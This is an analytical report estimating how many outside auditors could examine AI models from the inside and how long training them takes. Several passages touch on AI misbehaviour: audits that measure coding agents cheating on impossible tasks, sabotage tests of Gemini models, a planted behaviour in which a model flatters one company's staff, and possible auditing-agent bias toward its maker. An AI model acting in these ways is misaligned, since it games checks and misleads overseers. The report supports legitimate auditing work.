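Scores from automated audits need interpretation because they can depend heavily on what the auditing model is given, and a client who saw only one score could misjudge the model. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure how readily coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the auditing model had records of the target's past behaviour on a related test, the score for one pair of models rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Across the experiment, most of the increase appeared even when the auditing model had only a summary of that test,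 without the records. Giving it a sample codebase instead lowered another pair's score from 4.8 to 1.3.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can repeat one systematic error across everything it analyses, whereas several people would be more likely to make different errors. It suggests that human experts check a random sample of the agent's explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. It also recommends testing the agent on cases with known answers. Both take little work compared with repeating the audit by hand, but the checker must be able to tell a good explanation from one that only sounds plausible.

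### The effect on staffing

The agents themselves run quickly. The agent Wang and colleagues chose took about five minutes per audit on their hardware, so running an audit three times would take about 15 minutes. Most of the delay, and probably most of the cost, comes from having people prepare the tests and check the results.

As a rough estimate, a difficult audit might take 200 person-hours without agents, about four times what AISI's blue team had for each model. Assistants would spend 120 of those hours running tests and sorting the output, and a competent auditor would spend the other 80 on hypotheses, false leads, confirmation and the report. If agents cut the assistants' share to 30 hours but add 20 hours of checking for the auditor, the total falls to 130. If the checking takes 50 hours, the total is 160. This split is assumed, not measured, but a saving of 20% to 35% seems plausible.

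All of that saving is in the assistants' hours. The competent auditor's time rises from 80 hours to between 100 and 130. Agents should also shorten some of the auditor's own tasks, for instance by suggesting hypotheses, which could bring that time back to about 80 hours. A cautious planner would therefore assume that agents remove about three-quarters of the assistants' hours and none of the competent auditor's.

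The assumption is too pessimistic for audits like Treutlein and colleagues', where the evidence is explicit once someone reads the right transcript. It may also soon be out of date. Tan and colleagues found that agents' scores closely followed their general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.80, so the next generation of models will probably do better. Anyone hiring for a multi-year programme should repeat the calculation each year.

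### Depending on the labs' models

Many of the strongest agents run on models sold by companies that an outside auditor might want to examine. These labs also build much of the auditing software. Anthropic developed Petri, and its staff helped create AuditBench. Google DeepMind built the system described in *Gram* (2026) and used it to test Gemini models for sabotage, finding misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated runs. An outside auditor that rents a lab's agent to check that lab's models gives up some of its independence.

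A model rented from a supplier may refuse the work. Slater and colleagues first used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge transcripts, but it refused so often that they replaced it. They also used GPT-5.6 to test whether coding agents would follow harmful instructions. OpenAI's safeguards blocked many of the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, and the researchers had to leave that model's audits out of their analysis. The safeguards may be reasonable in general, but here a supplier's rules determined which tests an auditor could run.

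The supplier may also be able to see what the auditor is looking for, since the prompts pass through its servers, and it can change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the audit. An agent might be too lenient when auditing its maker's products. AuditBench includes a roughly similar behaviour, planted as a test case, in which a model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The experiments above were not designed to test whether any commercial agent favours its maker, so an auditor has no good grounds for assuming or dismissing such bias.

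Open-weight agents solve part of the problem. An auditor can run one privately, keep the same version for as long as necessary and examine its internals. Slater and colleagues replaced a judge that refused with a panel of three open-weight models. In Tan and colleagues' test, Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, effectively tied for first with Claude Opus 5, scoring 65.8 overall against 65.4. But Tan and colleagues ran Kimi K3 through Cursor, a commercial coding product, so their result doesn't show how easily a small organisation could host it.

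Wang and colleagues hosted their agent themselves. They tried five open-weight models and chose Gemma 4 31B because its audits earned scores closest to those of GPT-5. Llama 3.3 70B did so badly that its audits earned the same score on all three models used for the comparison, so an auditor can't assume that any large open-weight model will work. Wang and colleagues also still relied on the labs, because Google makes Gemma, and OpenAI makes both GPT-5 and the model that graded the audits.

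The conflict is milder for the consumer group with the shopping assistant, as long as the company that sells the agent didn't also make the assistant or its base model. The group could run one open-weight agent and one commercial agent from an unconnected company, and have a person review the cases where they disagree. If both agents had learned similar habits from similar data, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks. To find out, the group would need to train a preference for an invented sponsor into a few copies of the base model, leave other copies unchanged, and see whether the agents can tell them apart. This test would need a senior auditor, though perhaps only for a week or two, and other organisations could reuse it.

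## How many people outside the labs could do the work

Nobody keeps a register of people qualified to audit AI models from the inside. A rough estimate for late 2026 is that about 75 people outside the frontier labs could do this work competently, with a plausible range of 25 to 200. About 20 of them would be senior auditors (range 5 to 65). Nearly all of them have other jobs, and together they could probably spare the equivalent of about five full-time auditors. These figures depend on a chain of assumptions, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

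### A count of AI safety organisations

A public count of AI safety organisations from September 2025 puts technical AI safety staff at about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) across 68 active organisations, or 604 in a corrected version. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE.

Ten of the organisations are labelled "interpretability", and together they have 122 FTEs. Anthropic accounts for 40 of these, leaving 82 outside the frontier labs.

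| Body | FTEs, September 2025 | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | 29 | Public benefit corporation |
| Transluce | 15 | Non-profit |
| David Bau's group | 12 | University |
| Timaeus | 8 | Probably non-profit |
| Max Tegmark's group | 5 | University |
| Tilde | 5 | Unclear |
| Guide Labs | 4 | Unclear |
| Simplex | 2 | Probably non-profit |
| Decode Research | 2 | Unclear |

Timaeus and Simplex are probably non-profits, since Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists charitable funders for the lines of research they pursue. If both are non-profits, companies employ between 29 and 40 of the 82 FTEs, depending on the three unclear cases. Goodfire alone has more than a third of the total, so what happens to Goodfire has a large effect on the supply.

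### What the count misses

The organisations in the count were found through ordinary web searches and an AI research tool, followed by visits to their websites. Each FTE figure is an informed guess based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications. This is a reasonable way to cover 70 organisations quickly, but readers soon found problems with it.

The count lists 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there thought the true figure was about 18. The same reader objected that the method finds people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses many who do similar work elsewhere, especially in universities. The count also omitted many Chinese groups, including some that do use the label. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, against 30 in the count. Some staff at safety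 organisations work on other things, which inflates the count, but the first reader expected the undercounting to outweigh this, and the author largely agreed.

One reader argued that the 2025 total is probably too low by 50–100% if later versions of the count keep finding people whom earlier ones missed. The author had made an earlier version in 2022, and the newer one gave much higher figures for the same past years. The estimate for 2016, for example, rose from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. But much of that increase may come from a change in the model rather than from newly found people. The author now assigns each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind gets 30 safety researchers in 2010.

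The count also misses some interpretability researchers because it gives each organisation only one label. It lists AISI's 50 technical FTEs under evaluations and the five at EleutherAI, an open research group, under language-model safety. The 82 therefore excludes both AISI's Model Transparency team and the EleutherAI members who have published a good deal on sparse autoencoders.

### Bringing the figures up to date

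Goodfire has grown since the count, though perhaps not in researchers. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies' hiring, listed 40 employees at Goodfire in mid-2026 and 23 open jobs, with more in marketing than in any other category. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is a better guide to the size of the research staff, with 18 authors at the company. Some researchers presumably worked on other projects, so 18 is a minimum. A central guess is 25 researchers, but there could be 35 if nearly everybody there does technical work.

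Transluce has grown, but it does more than interpretability. In one job advert, it describes itself as growing from 15 to more than 30 employees. In another, *AI Behavior Engineer*, it gives its speciality as behavioural evaluations of frontier systems. Not all the new staff will be able to work with a model's internals. Suppose that 15 of its employees can, with 8 and 25 as the low and high figures.

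The other seven bodies had 38 FTEs in 2025. By the count's estimate, technical AI safety staff had been growing by 21% a year, which would bring 38 to about 48 over 15 months. That growth rate is probably too low, because it comes from a model that treats each organisation as having been its present size since it opened, which overstates how large the field used to be. The high figure of 57 assumes 50% growth over the 15 months, and the low figure of 38 assumes none.

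Adding these together and rounding to the nearest five gives 65, 90 or 115 practitioners at the nine named bodies.

### Adding the people it left out

AISI has an estimated 5 to 15 interpretability staff, and EleutherAI and other research organisations with different labels have an estimated 10 to 25. Together they add another 15 to 40 people, with a central estimate of 25.

University groups are much harder to count. The 2025 count lists only two under interpretability, but there are clearly many more. NEMI (2026), a New England workshop on mechanistic interpretability held in August, had five student organisers and three senior committee members from Boston University, which does not appear anywhere in the count. Those eight are only the people from one university who volunteered to run a workshop, so the total for all universities could easily exceed the number at the nine named bodies.

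The central assumption is 20 missing groups with an average of five people who do interpretability, or 100 people. The low case has 10 groups of four, and the high case has 40 groups of six. These group sizes are below the average of Bau's group (12) and Tegmark's (5) because many of the missing groups will do interpretability alongside other research. The count includes groups in China. A Western client might not be able to hire them to audit a frontier model, but they could audit an open-weight model from anywhere.

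Some people will appear in the count twice. Goodfire counts professors on leave among its staff, and their universities may still list them. Jacob Steinhardt is a professor at Berkeley and chief executive of Transluce, according to SCAI's profile *Jacob STEINHARDT*, from an AI conference run by Singapore's government. His Berkeley research group has its own entry in the count. But the overlap is probably a handful of people, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many groups there are.

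Altogether this makes 215 outside practitioners, with a low figure of 120 and a high one of 395.

### Checking the total against other measures

Arb Research estimates a range of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for each line of interpretability research. The fourteen ranges add up to about 380–930 FTEs, but that is far too high as a headcount because it includes the frontier labs and the same people appear under several headings. Neel Nanda is listed under five of the fourteen, and "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60 FTEs. Arb Research also spent only about two hours on each entry.

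The largest single heading is more useful than the sum of the headings, because nobody should appear twice within one heading. Arb Research puts reverse engineering at 100–200 FTEs, so the whole field, labs included, must be at least that big. An outside total of 215 fits between this floor and the inflated sum. The low total of 120 also fits if the labs employ a large share of the field.

Another check is the number of submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which has run three times, each time alongside a large machine-learning conference. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports that submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Submissions more than doubled between the last two workshops, which were only seven months apart, but the number of skilled people can hardly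 have grown that much in that time.

Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the workshop's programme, found several reasons why submissions had grown faster than the field. Single-author papers rose from about 13 (9% of submissions) to about 190 (24%), which accounts for over a quarter of the increase. One person was first author of six submissions. The chairs also ran every paper through Pangram, which detects AI-written text, and found much more of it than in earlier years, particularly in single-author papers. They rejected 59 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or fabricated references.

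The 801 submissions in 2026 had at most about 725 first authors. About 152 of the submissions (19%) came from people who were first author of more than one, so those papers had at most 76 first authors. Many of the 725 will have been students on a first project, or employees of frontier labs.

A stricter measure is the number of posters the workshop could show in person, roughly 200. If each had a different lead author, and a quarter of those lead authors worked at frontier labs, which is a guess, about 150 would be outside practitioners. This count leaves out co-authors, people who published elsewhere, and people whose papers the workshop accepted as virtual posters for lack of space. It also includes people who will never write another interpretability paper. Still, 150 is close enough to 215 to be reassuring.

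Other gatherings are less informative:

| Measure | Figure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | Over 600 | Includes lab staff and curious visitors |
| Submissions to BlackboxNLP 2025 | 99, of which 54 accepted | Covers only language-processing researchers, some of whom also submit elsewhere |
| Attendance at NEMI 2026 | No figure | Open to people with any level of experience |
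| Size of the community, according to a podcast host | "Hundreds" | Includes the labs, and everyone who contributes at all |

The attendance figure comes from *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 edition. BlackboxNLP, an older workshop on explaining how language models work, accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts in 2025. Its contributors are probably among the academics whom a count of AI safety organisations would miss. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast gave the last figure when introducing Nanda. None of these figures rules out an outside total of 120 or 395.

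### From practitioners to auditors

The share of practitioners who would pass the blind test for a competent auditor is probably well below 100%, even among those with strong publications. Someone can do good interpretability research for years without having to decide whether an unfamiliar model is safe to use. Researchers normally pick questions that the available methods can answer and can drop them if nothing turns up, while an auditor has to reach a verdict on whatever model the client brings.

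Nobody has run that test on a large group, so any percentage is a judgement. Goodfire's September 2026 paper gives a rough idea of how a strong team divides responsibility. Six of its 18 authors were core contributors and three had senior roles. If all nine could work as competent auditors, the share would be 50%. The three senior authors alone make up 17%. These seem like sensible upper limits for the field as a whole, because Goodfire can hire selectively and most university groups consist largely of students.

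The low figure is 20%, in case most researchers would do no better than the specialists on the blue team in AISI's game. The central figure is 35%. The estimate counts a fifth, a quarter or a third of those who pass as senior auditors.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners at the nine named bodies | 65 | 90 | 115 |
| Practitioners at bodies with other labels | 15 | 25 | 40 |
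| Practitioners in missing university groups | 40 | 100 | 240 |
| **All outside practitioners** | **120** | **215** | **395** |
| Share who are competent auditors | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| **Competent auditors, including senior ones** | **24** | **75** | **198** |
| **Senior auditors** | **5** | **19** | **66** |

The low column combines every pessimistic assumption and the high column every optimistic one, so the true number is unlikely to be at either end. The sum also counts one FTE as one person, which slightly understates the number of people where several work part-time.

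Published work is becoming less useful for finding these people. Arditi and colleagues found that 17% of the 2026 workshop's reviews consisted entirely of text that Pangram flagged as AI-written. On 24 heavily AI-written papers that had both AI-written and human reviews, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. Spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as its best, were a better sign, since over 90% of them had little or no flagged text. An employer who used to shortlist anyone with a paper at this workshop should now probably look for a spotlight paper or set a practical test.

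### Able to audit and free to audit

The 75 people in the central estimate are busy with theses, products or government priorities, and their best-known employers already have large clients.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will assess the company's models and safeguards from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire and Transluce are the two largest interpretability employers outside the labs in the 2025 count. Outside auditors should do this kind of work, but staff who are doing it are not available to anyone else. Afterwards, a client who wants OpenAI's models checked may prefer people who have not worked with OpenAI. The company's protocols cover conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods, so it evidently sees some risk there too.

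Demand for the same few organisations is likely to grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the four good choices but judged that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In September, responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman promised outside evaluators with the same access as employees. If both companies carry out their pledges in full, they will need more of these people, for longer.

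A lab could also take some of them out of the outside supply by buying their employer. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, which Anthropic already backs. On the central figures, such a purchase would remove 25 practitioners at once, more than a quarter of those at the nine named bodies.

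To estimate how much auditing time is available, suppose Goodfire and Transluce are fully occupied. They employ about 40 of the 215 practitioners, and at the average rate 14 of those would be competent auditors. That is probably an underestimate, because both can be selective in hiring. Excluding those 14 leaves 61 people. If each could spare one month a year for an audit, they would provide about five full-time equivalents. Two weeks each would provide 2.5, and three months each would provide 15.

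About 15 of the 61 auditors would be senior. If each gave a month a year, together they would fill little more than one full-time post. A body running several difficult audits at once, each with its own senior lead, would have to book those leads well in advance.

Supply is less of a problem for a single small audit. The consumer group with the shopping assistant needs one competent auditor for perhaps 80 to 130 hours, which is less than a month's work. The hard part would be finding that person, because the organisations with public profiles are busy, and nearly half of the estimated practitioners are in university groups that do not advertise audits and may never have done one.

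### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time, and leaving the others at their central values, shows where better information would help:

| Assumption | Range | Competent auditors (central figure 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners at the nine named bodies | 65–115 | 67–84 |
| Practitioners at bodies with other labels | 15–40 | 72–81 |
| Practitioners in missing university groups | 40–240 | 54–124 |
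| Share who are competent | 20–50% | 43–108 |

The estimate of how many people could audit depends about equally on the assumptions about university groups and about the share of people who are competent. Either can change the estimate by a factor of more than two, while who works at Goodfire or Transluce hardly affects it. For senior auditors, the assumptions about skill matter more, and varying them alone moves the central estimate of 19 to anywhere between 9 and 36.

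The time each person could spare matters most to a client. Raising it from two weeks to three months increases the available supply sixfold, and there is almost no evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

It would be far easier to find out how much time practitioners have than to measure what share of them are competent. Measuring the competent share would mean giving the blind test to many people. If 30 practitioners took it and about a third passed, the margin of error would be roughly 17 percentage points either way, which is no narrower than the range assumed above. Testing 100 would bring it down to about 9 points, but somebody would have to build the test models and persuade 100 busy researchers to take part. To find out how much time people have, a funder could write to the lead author on each workshop paper from the past two years and ask how many weeks they could give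 to an audit next year, at what price, and which companies they could not audit because of existing ties.

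## How long it takes to train an auditor

Because so few auditors are available, an outside body may have to train its own. A capable Python programmer who knows nothing about interpretability could probably become an audit assistant after one to three months of full-time training, a competent auditor after 10 to 17 months, and a senior auditor after three to five years. The first range is based on published courses. The other two are rougher because nobody seems to have followed trainees until they could pass a blind audit.

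### The first three months

Neel Nanda, who had mentored about 50 junior researchers by mid-2025, advises newcomers to learn only the basics before starting research. As of September 2025, he allowed at most a month for this, or about 200 working hours, for someone who already knew some machine learning. A programmer who didn't would need another one to three weeks. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a five-week course in London, spends one week on these fundamentals, and its mid-2026 participants thought they would have needed 2.6 weeks to learn them alone.

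In the first month of Nanda's plan, the learner studies linear algebra and writes a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch. They also practise a few techniques until they can code each one on a small model. The techniques he considers essential are linear probes, activation patching, using an existing sparse autoencoder, and reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly. The learner can look things up or ask an AI model for help, but must be able to explain how each technique works.

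One of his exercises illustrates the level. The learner has an AI model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, records a small model's activations on each, and subtracts the sad average from the happy average. Steering the small model along this direction should make its writing happier, and another AI model can score whether it does. The arithmetic is simple, but mistakes are easy to make. The first token of a prompt often has abnormal activations, which distort the averages unless the learner excludes it. The effect also depends heavily on the steering strength, so someone who tries only one value may wrongly conclude that the direction does nothing.

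The learner spends the next two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each. One project might be to repeat a published result on a newer model. Another might be to take a model trained to keep a secret word and try every available method of finding the word, which is already a miniature audit. Nanda recommends changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and spending at least an hour after each project reviewing what went wrong.

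From then on, the learner works in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping most projects at the end of each sprint and continuing only those that are going well. Nanda sets no end date for this stage. He warns that his curriculum prepares people for independent or academic research, and that most industry labs expect much stronger engineering. The curriculum is probably enough preparation for auditing an open-weight shopping assistant, but an auditor working inside a frontier lab's own systems would need stronger engineering skills.

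### Quick skills and slow skills

Nanda sorts research skills by how soon a learner finds out whether they got something right, because people learn faster when feedback comes quickly. His categories correspond fairly well to the work of an audit:

| Feedback comes after | Research skill | Example from an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments | Training a probe to a supervisor's plan |
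| Days | Understanding concepts, exploring without getting stuck, writing up results | Getting to know an unfamiliar model |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, knowing when to give up | Dropping a false lead |
| Months | Thinking of good research questions | Devising a method when the standard ones fail |

Learning to read the result of a single experiment is quick, but Nanda says that learning to notice when a convincing result doesn't support the conclusion is slow. A competent auditor needs this second skill, though an assistant can manage without it if a supervisor has it.

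People in the field call the skills that are slow to learn "research taste". Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing whether an idea is good often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. At four times a year, a researcher would need two and a half years to see how ten ideas turned out.

A mentor can speed this up by telling the learner in a few minutes that an experiment is not worth running, which the learner might otherwise take a month to discover. Nanda suggests that learners write down what they expect the mentor to say before each meeting, then work out afterwards why any predictions were wrong. Mentors also suggest the first problems, look for flaws in the results, and press the learner to abandon unpromising projects. Mentors take years to develop this judgement, but they can apply it in little time. Nanda,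 for example, spends an hour and a half a week with each pair of researchers he supervises.

Trainee auditors can get feedback faster than trainee researchers, because they can play an auditing game and find out within days whether their judgement was right. Someone who plays one game a month, with two models in each, gets 24 scored verdicts a year. Practice on planted behaviours may not carry over fully to real ones, but it should still teach trainees to reject false leads much faster than waiting for research projects to succeed or fail.

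AI tools have probably shortened the quick stages since Nanda wrote his advice. He had already noticed that one group of trainees was much better than the group six months earlier, and thought that better AI models explained a good part of the difference. But the skills that AI speeds up most are the ones that investigator agents can largely replace. Nanda advises learners not to copy AI-written code into their exercises, and to rewrite the key experiments by hand before publishing if AI wrote most of the original code. A trainee who skips this may be able to produce results but not check them.

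### One week of interpretability at ARENA

The best recent data on the early stages of an auditor's training come from ARENA's eighth course, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. After an optional week of fundamentals, participants spent one week each on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), tests of model behaviour, and a project of their own. They worked through coding exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help.

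In five days, the interpretability week covered probes, sparse autoencoders, steering, and finding circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a particular task. It also covered activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Several participants found the pace more intense than in the rest of the course, and some reported that they and others got through only about half of the material.

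The 26 people who finished ARENA's course rated themselves out of 10 before it began and on its last day. Their average rating rose from 3.7 to about 6.4 for interpretability, from 4.3 to 7.9 for finding circuits, and from 6.6 to 9.2 for building a one-layer transformer. They estimated that learning the week's material to the same standard on their own would have taken 2.4 weeks.

That estimate was 3.2 weeks on the previous course, in January and February 2026, and 3.5 weeks on the one before. Better AI tutors may partly explain the change. The latest group was also the most academically senior so far, with 12 of the 26 holding or working towards a doctorate. This group may also have learned less. The previous group started from the same average rating of 3.7 but finished at 7.0, according to ARENA.

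These ratings don't show that anyone could carry out an audit. ARENA's scale runs from complete beginner to complete expert, and a person's idea of an expert is likely to change during the course. After the course, 16 of the 26 gave themselves full marks for building a toy transformer, a task that Nanda sets for a learner's first month. ARENA tried to check for misjudgement by asking participants whether their first ratings had been accurate, but this check also relied on self-assessment. Most said their ratings were accurate, a sizeable minority said they were too low, and two said they were too high.

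The exercises also differ from an audit. Each one tells the participant which method to use and has a known solution, whereas an auditor has to choose the method and may be examining a model with nothing wrong with it. Participants seem to have noticed a similar gap, since they asked ARENA for more on model organisms, models deliberately trained to misbehave.

ARENA had 571 applicants for about 30 places and tested their programming before admitting them. An outside body that put its existing staff through the same exercises should expect slower progress.

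### Fellowships, doctorates and part-time courses

In a fellowship, people practise the techniques that ARENA teaches by working on an open question. The best-known provider is MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers. *Summer 2026*, MATS's page for applicants, describes a full-time programme of 10 to 12 weeks in which each fellow works on a research project and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and obstacles. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied.

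Nanda's own group within MATS has a longer selection process. In 2025, applicants spent 12 to 20 hours on a research problem of their choice. About 32 then did five weeks online, ending with a two-week sprint, and about eight continued for 12 weeks in person. Nearly all his recent fellows had published a paper at a leading conference as joint first author. In one group of eight, five arrived with very little interpretability experience.

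When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, it put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That figure has probably risen. MATS says each fellow received $27,000 in stipend and computing budget combined in summer 2026, and its monthly amounts for the ten-week autumn programme come to about $30,000. For the 12-week winter 2027 programme, it offers $6,400 a month plus up to $16,000 a month for computing, or as much as $62,000 in total. Housing, meals and travel are extra. A trainee who works mainly on small open-weight models would need much less computing.

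A doctorate takes four to six years. Nanda thinks its main strength is freedom, because a student can spend years on a question that no company would fund and learns to set their own research agenda. This prepares students well to become senior auditors, who have to devise new methods. But he also thinks the pressure to publish discourages researchers from admitting the limits of their work, which an auditor needs to do. The quality of supervision also varies widely. Nanda, who has no doctorate himself, suggests that students review their alternatives every six months and feel free to leave, or to take a year away and come back.

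Part-time courses suit people who can't give up a job. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met on 14 Saturdays and worked through ARENA's exercises, covering about one ARENA day each week. Five weeks covered transformers and interpretability. Including the average of 3 hours 25 minutes that participants studied between sessions, those five weeks come to about 55 hours, well short of Nanda's 200.

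The strongest argument for TARA is its completion rate. Of 21 participants, 19 finished the course, though on average they estimated only a 41.8% chance of completing the curriculum alone. One ARENA participant likewise valued that course more for getting them to learn the material at all than for its speed. Estimates of how long self-study takes exclude people who give up.

| Route | Length | Cost per trainee |
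|---|---|---|
| TARA | 14 weeks, part-time | A$899 on average, A$382 for one more |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | Perhaps £10,000–15,000 (estimate) |
| MATS, main programme | 10–12 weeks | $40,800 for one more |
| MATS, extension | 6–12 months | $38,000–77,000 in stipends, at the winter 2027 rate (estimate) |
| Doctorate | 4–6 years | Varies by country and university |

TARA was cheap partly because volunteers organised it and the venues were free. ARENA does not publish a cost per trainee, so the figure for it is an estimate based on the £817,200 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). The estimate assumes that the grant paid for two or three courses of 28 people each.

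### Are months enough?

Some people in the field say training takes months or less. MATS's *AI Interpretability*, an older description of Nanda's group, says the field is so young that it doesn't take long to learn enough to do original and useful research. ARENA claimed in early 2026 that its interpretability week had turned beginners into "competent practitioners" who could contribute to research alone or with others.

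Both claims are about research, and MATS adds that learning is especially quick when Nanda is there to say what to prioritise. A fellow's paper therefore shows what the fellow and the mentor can do together. The mentor can reject a weak idea in the first week and spot an unconvincing result before anyone else sees it. The fellow would have to do both alone when auditing an unfamiliar model for a client waiting for a verdict. The papers are good evidence that a carefully selected person can become very useful on a supervised audit within months, but weak evidence that the same person could run an audit.

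The argument that training takes years is mostly about research taste, and a competent auditor needs only some of that. The hardest part to learn is choosing a good question, but in an audit the client usually provides the question. Learning to reject false leads is also slow, though auditing games can speed it up. A senior auditor needs more research taste, because adapting a method that has failed is a research problem.

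Even senior auditors may need fairly few years to train. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people who join a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members extremely fast, and his own rise took about four years. By August 2025, two of his former fellows were leading research teams at AISI. But the most experienced people in a young field are experienced only relative to their peers, and the specialists in AISI's auditing game still got most of their verdicts wrong.

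The two claims are therefore mostly about different grades. Adding up the stages gives a rough timetable for full-time training:

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning fundamentals | 1–3 weeks | ARENA participants, taught and alone |
| Interpretability basics | 2–4 weeks | ARENA participants' estimate for learning alone; Nanda's limit of a month |
| Small projects | 2–4 weeks | Nanda |
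| **Audit assistant** | **5–11 weeks in total** | Sum of the above |
| Research project with a mentor | 10–12 weeks | MATS main programme |
| Further supervised work | 6–12 months | MATS extension |
| **Competent auditor** | **10–17 months in total** | Sum of the above |
| Leading audits, training others, adapting methods | 2–4 years | Judgement, from doctorates and the careers above |
| **Senior auditor** | **3–5 years in total** | Sum of the above, rounded |

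The figure for a competent auditor is the least reliable because it assumes that someone who has completed a fellowship and an extension could pass a blind test, which nobody has checked. If only about 35% of existing practitioners would pass, as estimated earlier, many trainees would still fail after 17 months. The range is better read as the time a well-chosen trainee might need, and employers should plan for some trainees to take longer or never become competent.

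### A one-year training plan

An outside body could save time by training people directly for audits instead of relying on research experience to carry over to auditing. It could select trainees with a task like Nanda's, where each candidate spends 12 to 20 hours on a small research problem and writes up what they learned. Training them in pairs would save the mentor's time. The plan below is meant to produce a competent auditor after a year.

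| Months | Work | Test before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | ARENA's online exercises, then small projects on models with known secrets | Carry out a written plan that contains a deliberate mistake |
| 3–5 | One research project with a weekly mentor meeting; assisting on real audits | Write a report that tests an innocent explanation for every main finding |
| 6–11 | Supervised audits and a practice game every month | State confidence that roughly matches the results |
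| 12 | Scored trial on ten unfamiliar models | Reach at least nine correct verdicts |

For the first test, the supervisor could specify the wrong chat format. Open-weight models differ in how they mark the start of each message, and the wrong markers can make a model perform slightly worse without producing an error. A trainee who is ready to be an assistant will report that the answers look odd instead of just submitting the corrupted results.

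For the final trial, a senior auditor would plant behaviours in some copies of an open-weight model and give the others harmless extra training. The trainee would not know how many copies had received only the harmless training. The open replication of Anthropic's model is suitable for practice but not for the trial, because its answer has been published. If the trainee can use investigator agents, two days per model seems reasonable, so the trial would take four weeks, though harder models would need longer.

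The trial should use ten models because a shorter one would let too many people pass by luck. Someone guessing at random would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time, but at least nine out of ten only 1% of the time. The examiner should also require the trainee to describe most of the planted behaviours correctly, because a trainee can correctly flag a model based on the wrong evidence.

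The examiner can score a trainee's confidence with a standard measure called the Brier score. For each model, the trainee states a probability p that it has a planted behaviour. The examiner sets y to 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it isn't, calculates (p − y)², and averages the results across models. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The blue team in the first phase of AISI's game scored about 0.6 at best, much worse than that baseline. The rules of that game pushed the team towards high probabilities, so the examiner should ask trainees only for honest ones.

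At MATS's winter 2027 rate, a year's stipend would be about $77,000 per trainee, not including computing or the mentor's time. Meeting a pair of trainees for an hour and a half a week would take the mentor about 75 hours a year. A senior auditor who could spare one month a year could mentor two pairs, but would have no time left to build the test models or lead an audit. Mentors' time is likely to limit most outside organizations more than money does.

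A trainee who passes still needs several years of increasingly difficult audits to become senior. They could start by planting behaviours for the next trainees to find, which would teach them how such behaviours look to the person who plants them. MATS has planned a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers, which might suit someone at this stage.

A supervisor can often tell well before the final trial that a trainee isn't ready. One warning sign is a steady supply of exciting results. Nanda advises being more suspicious of these than of dull ones, because most true findings are not exciting and many false ones are. He has also seen new researchers become confident in their ideas long before they can recognise the bad ones. A supervisor can ask a trainee about a favourite idea that turned out to be wrong. A trainee who can't think of one probably hasn't been testing their ideas hard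 enough.

Other signs appear in the written work. The trainee may present only the most striking examples instead of a random sample, which would give a fairer picture, or use an elaborate method without checking whether a simple prompt change works as well. They may be unable to explain code that an agent wrote for them. A trainee who is still surprised by the mentor's objections after several months has not yet learned to raise them without help.

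The shopping assistant would make a good practical test. Suppose a trainee finds and strengthens a feature that responds to the sponsor's brand, and the model then recommends that brand more often. A trainee who reports this as proof of paid-for favouritism should remain in an assisting role for now. One who is close to ready would first strengthen the features for several rival brands, expecting much the same effect.

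## How many people the programmes produce and where they go

AI safety research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about ten times the estimated number of people who do interpretability outside the frontier labs. In a rough model, the fellowships add only about 55 outside interpretability practitioners a year, or about 25 after subtracting the people who leave. Few of the 55 will be able to run an audit soon, because too few senior people have time to train them.

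### Yearly output

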